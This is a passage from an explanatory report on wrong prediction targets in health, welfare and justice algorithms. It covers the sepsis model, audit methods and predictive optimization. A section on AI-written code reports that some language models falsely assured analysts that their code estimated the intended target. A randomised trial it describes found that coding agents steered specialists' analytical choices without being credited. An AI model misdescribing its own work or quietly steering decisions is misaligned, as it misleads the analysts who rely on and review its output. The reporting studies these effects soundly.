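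High apparent stakes do not guarantee a good target either. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. An outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors received the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily notice the pattern.

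The outcome used to judge the model may partly explain its poor results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists "nonclinical outcome labels" as one possible reason. Another is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

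Epic trained a second version on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that it beat the first at all four health systems they studied. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Even the new target depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three accepted definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. One yielded 5,832 cases of sepsis and another only 2,366. The model's ranking accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

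The sepsis model is good evidence against the idea that wrong targets are mainly a low-tier problem, but it gives less reason for confidence in the present tiers. Hospitals adopted the tool untested despite the obvious stakes. Those stakes did give outside researchers a reason to test it, and the second version fixed some of the faults in the first. A billing model with a similar fault might never be tested by outside researchers.

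Scrutiny also takes money and staff time. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how a team at UC Davis Health met over two years to create a bias review and apply it to a model for selecting patients for care management. Much of that effort went into designing the method, so later reviews should be quicker, but few small hospitals could spare the specialists. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong and colleagues give for hospitals skipping checks, including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the harm and having no financial incentive.

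A strict duty to check every model could hurt the hospitals with the fewest resources. Chang and colleagues report that only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. Among hospitals that used it, 31% of independent hospitals checked most or all of their models for bias, compared with 62% of those in larger systems. Many independent hospitals might respond to a costly new duty by giving up useful tools. Nong and colleagues themselves prefer "targeted policies" that help poorly funded hospitals evaluate AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

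Reviewing a model before using it also delays its benefits. In the Penn Medicine trial, adding an automated call produced about one more completed visit for every 53 high-risk patients. If a similar health system with 50,000 such patients a year spent a year reviewing its model before making any calls, its patients would complete roughly 940 fewer visits.

Hospitals could share some of the work of examining these systems. Four in five hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient-record software. Each hospital needs its own accuracy test because patients differ between hospitals, but the same product usually has the same target everywhere. One good examination of the target could therefore help hundreds of hospitals, as long as each still considers whether the target suits its own goal and how it will use the score.

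Some laws already cover the kinds of systems that critics say get too little scrutiny under tiering. The EU's high-risk list includes systems that only flag benefit claims, and Colorado's original law covered decisions about access to important services. The criticism applies better to rules that separate clinical from administrative software, such as US medical device law.

Moving a system to a higher tier might also achieve little if the extra checks use only the recorded outcome. This is the strongest objection to reforming the tiers alone, because it suggests that regulators should first change what the checks include.

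### Data that could settle the question

The evidence makes it plausible that low-tier systems get less scrutiny, at least in American hospitals, but it doesn't show that they get too little. Checking scheduling tools less often is sensible if their targets are rarely wrong or if wrong targets do little harm. To show that tiering systematically underweights wrong targets, researchers would need to find out how often low-tier systems have wrong targets and compare the resulting harm with that from higher tiers.

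A public register of systems in every tier would be a good start. For each system it would need to record:

- the prediction target and the intended goal
- the action that follows a score, and any later change in it
- the number of people scored each year
- the checks carried out, including the outcome used in each
- the results of those checks, including when they found nothing wrong.

Researchers could then audit a random sample from each tier, using the same methods and without telling the auditors which tier each system was in. Random selection matters because organisations that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than the rest. If 20% of low-tier systems and 10% of high-tier systems had a wrong target, about 200 audits in each tier would usually be enough to detect the difference. The auditors would also need to estimate how many people each error affected and how badly,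 since a higher error rate could still mean less harm. Repeating the audits after two or three years would show how often the systems' uses change over time.

American federal agencies have to list their lower-impact AI uses, and Canadian departments publish their impact assessments. But neither scheme requires them to test whether what a system predicts matches its intended goal.

In its 2026 questionnaire, the American Hospital Association already asks hospitals whether they routinely use particular tools, including a sepsis alert, a fall-risk score and an AI billing system. It could fill one gap with little extra work by also asking whether they have checked each tool, and against what outcome.

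## Tests that can find a wrong target before use

Testing a model only against the outcome in its training data cannot show that this outcome is the wrong one. A test for that needs information the model's makers left out, such as a better measure of the goal, a second plausible target or a record of whom staff helped in the past. The methods below add such information, and an organisation can usually apply them to old records before the model affects anyone.

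### Comparing the ideal target with the actual one

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, describe an audit based on their work with dozens of organisations, mostly in health care. In that work, they found wrong targets far more often than models that predicted the right target badly for some groups. In outline, the organisation does the following:

1. It lists every algorithm it uses, including simple scoring rules, and makes a senior person responsible for the list.
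2. For each algorithm, it writes down the *ideal target* (what the algorithm should predict) and the *actual target* (what it does predict).
3. It compares the scores with a measure of the ideal target, separately for each group.
4. It retrains the model on a better target or stops using it.

Even finding the actual target can take work. In the playbook's main example, an analyst asks the head of a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts and is told "risk". The analyst learns only from the developer's promotional material that the model predicts medical spending. To find the ideal target, the analyst then asks which decision the score is for.

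Step 3 uses the method that exposed the problem with the cost score. The analyst sorts patients by score, plots each group's average on a better measure against the score, and looks for a gap between the groups' lines. The analyst then repeats this with other measures, because each has its own weaknesses. When Optum and the researchers tried relabelling, as in step 4, it removed 84% of the measured gap in illness.

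Sometimes an organisation has to build a better measure before it can test the existing one. American emergency departments commonly decide who is seen first using a rule based partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, and resource use can vary with race and insurance. At one medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, and translated the list into diagnoses and test results. The existing rule caught these conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients.

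Another partner wanted to find people with diabetes whose blood sugar was high. A model trained on all patients would have treated those without a test result as if their blood sugar were normal. So the partner trained a model only on tested patients, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to untested patients with high scores. The kits would check the model's predictions for untested patients, who may differ from tested ones in ways the model cannot learn from its data.

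The audit has three main limits. It requires a better measure, and none exists for the day a nursing-home patient stopped needing skilled care. It also requires data on who belongs to each group, although analysts without this data can estimate race from surnames and addresses. Finally, the chart only shows differences between groups. If a target is equally wrong for everyone, the lines will overlap, and only the written comparison in step 2 can reveal the problem.

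The written comparison can also be wrong. For clinic scheduling, Obermeyer and colleagues give the ideal target as a voluntary no-show and the actual target as any no-show. But a clinic that double-books needs to know whether the slot will be empty for any reason, and one that offers transport needs to find the patients who will miss their visit involuntarily. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the ideal target depends on the decision, so the form should also have a column for the action that follows a score.

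### Testing for something the model should not predict

Coston turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. The analyst names one or more *permissible proxies*, recorded outcomes that reasonably stand in for the goal, and an *impermissible proxy*, which the model should not predict. A law school that wants to admit students who will do well might choose grades and passing the bar exam as permissible proxies, and race or gender as the impermissible one. The test checks whether the model's score predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

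The analyst first calibrates the score separately for each outcome, using records set aside for this purpose, so that one score gives a probability for each outcome. A score of 0.7 might correspond to an 80% chance of passing the bar and a 55% chance of being a woman. The analyst then calculates a *loss* for each outcome, which is larger the further the probability was from what happened. Under log loss, a common measure, the loss for a woman with this score who passed the bar is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 for the exam and −ln 0.55 = 0.60 for gender.

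Let L̃ be the loss for the impermissible proxy and L₁, …, L_M the losses for the M permissible ones. Coston defines *loss discriminance* as

E[L̃] > E[L_j] for every j from 1 to M

To pass, the model must have a higher loss on the impermissible proxy than on each permissible one. The test starts from the assumption that it does not. With one permissible proxy, the test checks whether the differences in loss are large and consistent enough to reject that assumption. With several, it ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank worst. The result is either "discriminant" or inconclusive. An inconclusive result does not prove that the model predicts the wrong thing, since the sample may have been too small.

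Coston trained a model on American law students' admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students, but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to hide information about race, did not pass either. Without the calibration step, it would have passed even though its raw scores still contained information about race, because those scores were far from the racial make-up of the data.

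The calibration may not fully correct for differences in how common the outcomes are. In the data, 93% of students were White, and about half had above-median first-year grades. If the score were a random number, after calibration it would give every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so even a random number would seem to predict race better. The concern about the law-school model still seems justified, because the model scored 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades on a measure of ranking accuracy that does not depend on how common an outcome is. An analyst should look at both measures before drawing a conclusion.

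The test also worked poorly on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Coston used re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and tested the score against being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass for age and narrowly missed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Its ranking accuracy was almost the same for re-arrest, age and race, between 0.68 and 0.70. Even among the quarter of defendants with the highest scores, only 31% were under 25, so the result for age may partly reflect how uncommon young defendants were.

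COMPAS might have passed the test for race with a slightly larger sample, but Coston warns that passing would not have made re-arrest a good measure of crime. The test does not check whether the proxies treated as permissible should be permitted. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use COMPAS scores for them too.

An organisation could use this test on a cost score by treating having several chronic conditions as a permissible outcome and high spending as an impermissible one. But it would first have to suspect that spending was a problem, and it would need good data on illness. The test also works only for yes-or-no outcomes, so the analyst would have to choose a cut-off for a cost or a length of stay.

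### Training on several targets

An organisation that has no clearly better measure can still find out how much its choice of target matters by training one model for each plausible target, with the same inputs and method, and comparing the people each model selects. In the cost-score study, changing the target raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14% to as much as 27%.

Suppose a hospital programme has 300 places, and two models trained on different targets agree on 180 patients and each pick 120 whom the other leaves out. Some disagreement is normal even when the target stays the same, so the hospital should retrain the first model on a different sample of records. If its two versions agree on 270 patients, most of the disagreement between the original two models comes from the difference in targets. Doctors can then read some of the 240 disputed files, without knowing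 which model picked which patient, and judge who needs the programme more.

The comparison alone cannot show which target is right, and it can give false reassurance if all the targets share a fault. For example, spending and diagnosed conditions both understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, so models trained on either could miss the same patients. A hospital that buys a finished score may also have no way to retrain the model behind it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest buying other data or collecting more in such cases, and suspending the tool if nothing works.

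### When nobody can observe the goal

For some goals, such as finding fraud, there is no usable record. Coston notes that researchers can still calculate how a model's accuracy and fairness would change under different assumptions about the link between the proxy and the goal. This is a form of *sensitivity analysis*.

Suppose a welfare agency's model flags 1,000 claims, and 600 of them contain an error. The agency doesn't know how many of the errors are deliberate, but thinks the share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Between 120 and 480 of the flagged claims, or 12% to 48%, would then be fraudulent. In the earlier example that counted an innocent family's losses, an accusation was worthwhile only if the chance of fraud was above 81%. The agency should therefore not treat a flag as grounds for an accusation, even if 80% of the errors are deliberate.

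The share of errors that are deliberate may also differ between groups. If it is 80% among fluent speakers of the language and only 20% among everyone else, a model that predicts errors equally well in both groups will be four times as likely to be right about fraud in the first. The agency might then pay to investigate a small random sample carefully, because it knows this share matters. The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the range, and a manager who assumes that 90% to 95% of errors are deliberate will get a reassuring answer.

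### Removing the effect of past decisions

The two earlier formulas for decision dependency rely on the people who got no help, with or without weights. Zhang and Coston also accept a third procedure, in which the analyst trains the model on everyone, includes the help as an input, and then sets that input to "no help" for every prediction. This keeps more of the data, but the predictions will be wrong if the model estimates the effect of the help incorrectly.

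All three tests need a reliable record of who got help and enough similar people who did not. If staff investigated 98% of one kind of family, each uninvestigated family of that kind gets a weight of 50, and a few unusual cases can determine the result. If help was rare, the correction may barely matter. In the healthcare data that Zhang and Coston used, only about 0.9% of records were for patients in the care programme.

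Even a good correction leaves a proxy such as cost in place, and none of the three is reliable if staff chose whom to help for reasons they did not record.

### Code written by AI systems

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, so the model may end up choosing the target and training data. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with decision dependency. They gave the same modelling tasks in child welfare, employment and healthcare to six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

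Each request had seven versions. The shortest described the general setting and the data. Three explained in ordinary words how the intervention affects outcomes, with increasing detail about the intended target. Of the other three, one gave a formal definition and an assumption, one gave instructions to train only on untreated cases, and one gave all of these. Each model answered every version 30 times for each dataset, including two datasets for child welfare, which produced 9,240 answers in total. The table shows the share of answers whose code used a suitable procedure.

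| Guidance in the request | Child welfare, earlier models | Employment, earlier models | Healthcare, earlier models | Child welfare, newer models | Employment, newer models | Healthcare, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 0% | 23% | 78% | 2% |
| Setting described | 51% | 51% | 57% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Setting and brief target | 56% | 79% | 67% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Setting and detailed target | 68% | 78% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
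| Formal target and assumption | 93% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training procedure | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A plain description of the setting was enough for the newer models, which is encouraging because a caseworker could write one. Without it, even they rarely got the healthcare task right. They may have done better in employment because they were familiar with the dataset, which researchers have used for decades to study this problem.

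When the newer models got no guidance, they mentioned the problem without fixing it in 86 of 150 child-welfare answers, 60 of 150 healthcare answers and 21 of 150 employment answers. In child welfare, 63 of the 86 warned explicitly that the code did not estimate the outcome without intervention, so an analyst who read the explanation could have asked for a correction. In healthcare, only 25 of the 60 gave this warning.

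Wrongly assuring an analyst that code estimates the intended target is worse than giving no assurance. Among the earlier models' answers to the three plain-language requests, 8.1% contained a claim to estimate the intended target when the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it. Only 2 of 1,350 answers from the newer models contained such a claim. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to check the code itself, including which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it makes predictions.

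Another language model scored the answers, though its verdicts on the code matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 cases in one sample. The team did not run the code. More importantly, the experiment covers only decision dependency, which has a known technical remedy. In the healthcare task, the outcome was always cost, and a model could get full marks without asking whether cost was a sensible measure of need. The success rates near 100% therefore provide little evidence about whether AI systems would notice the mistake in the Optum case.

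### Analysts who adopt the agent's choice

A human analyst could catch such a mistake, but may not look for it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which they gave 50 specialists in causal analysis an AI coding agent and data on an advisory programme for farmers. Each specialist had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. Each decision had two defensible options and, unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour.

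One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, according to Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The two measures could easily lead to different conclusions about a programme that helps farmers grow more by spending more. The 92% mentioned earlier, which Zhang and Coston cite, is the share who followed their agent on this decision. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the share at 86% across all four analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agents' assigned preferences on these decisions also predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

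Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. So someone who later reviewed the analysis would have had little chance of learning where the choice of outcome came from.

Both options were reasonable, so these specialists did not make a mistake by following the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agents had instructions to argue honestly and to change their minds if the data clearly contradicted them. The trial therefore cannot show how often analysts would accept a plainly bad target. It was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, an effect this large is hard to explain by chance.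 It suggests that an organisation should write down its intended goal and ideal target before an analyst opens a session with an agent, so that it has something to compare the agent's choice with.

### The cost of a minimal check

The cheapest useful check is a single page for each system that lists the intended goal, the prediction target, the action that follows a score, and the people harmed if the score is wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues don't report what their audit cost, so this estimate rests on assumptions. If an analyst spends eight hours tracing the target through the documentation, three people who use the score or know those it affects spend two hours each, and writing and discussing the page takes another six, the total is 20 hours, or $2,000 at $100 an hour. A hospital with 40 models would spend $80,000, or about five months of one person's working time. Updates would cost less.

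In the earlier example of a small group of clinics, a scheduling model caused an expected $20,000 of harm a year. A test costing $2,000 would pay for itself in the first year if it had a 10% chance of exposing a wrong target and getting it corrected.

A page like this could have exposed the mismatch in most of the five cases. Nobody needs data to notice that spending differs from illness, that an incorrect form differs from fraud, or that the day a patient left differs from the day they stopped needing care. In the appointment case, the target would have looked fine, but the action column might have prompted someone to ask who waits when two patients are booked into the same slot.

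It costs more to measure how much harm the mismatch does. If a hospital already holds suitable data, comparing scores with a better measure for each group might take an analyst three weeks and cost $12,000 at the same rate. If no better measure exists, experts have to create one. Having clinicians review 200 nursing-home stays for an hour each, at $150 an hour, would cost $30,000. An organisation could reserve these steps for systems whose page shows a doubtful target or a serious loss. This tiering would take the target into account.

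People could still ignore what they learned from the page. Facebook had reason to doubt its engagement formula from its own surveys in 2018, but it kept judging proposed changes partly by their effect on that formula.

### Whether some systems should be built at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that better tests are enough. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and Optum's cost score.

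Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws in systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. The target may not match the goal, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The training data may differ from the people scored, and there are limits on how well anyone can predict a life. The system may also perform unequally between groups, its decisions may be difficult to contest, and people may try to game it. The researchers found full or partial evidence of each flaw in all eight cases they examined. They conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default and that its developer should have to justify it before use. They argue that the public currently has to prove harm afterwards.

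Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of whether each teenager will have an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. The system favours teenagers from wealthy neighbourhoods, families move house to improve their scores, and teenagers who fail cannot find out why. Wang and colleagues think most people would reject this system at once, and that many existing systems seem acceptable only because people are used to them.

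A common reply is that the alternatives are worse. Johnson and Zhang, in a paper that Wang and colleagues discuss, argue that officials who write ordinary eligibility rules rarely make their goals precise or test whether the rules achieve them. The resulting categories are crude, and interest groups can lobby to have their members included. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but answer that governments could test their rules, and that simple formulas worked out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. However, a simple formula can have the wrong target too. An official who ranks patients by hand, using last year's hospital bills, will make much the same mistake as Optum's model.

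Another reply, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is that many decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because taking the umbrella does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem of this kind in their analysis. Bail seems to come closest, since jail certainly prevents a defendant from missing court. But a judge who could also order a reminder or a lift to the courthouse would need to know which of these works for whom, and a risk score does not provide that.

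The strongest evidence against a general presumption comes from systems that have helped people. In the Penn Medicine trial, patients whom a no-show model selected for an extra automated call completed more visits. The trial did not compare this with calling everyone, so the model may have added little, but a developer could use such a trial to justify a system under the rule that Wang and colleagues propose. All four critics later co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues with about 30 other researchers, including Coston and Raji. That paper treats introducing a prediction as a policy change whose effects researchers should measure, which is more compatible with using some of these systems than the earlier paper's title suggests.

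The presumption would be expensive to apply if it required a randomised trial of every reminder list. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting the need for justification vary with the application. But an organisation would then have to judge how serious each application is, and it could make the same error again if it didn't examine the target first.
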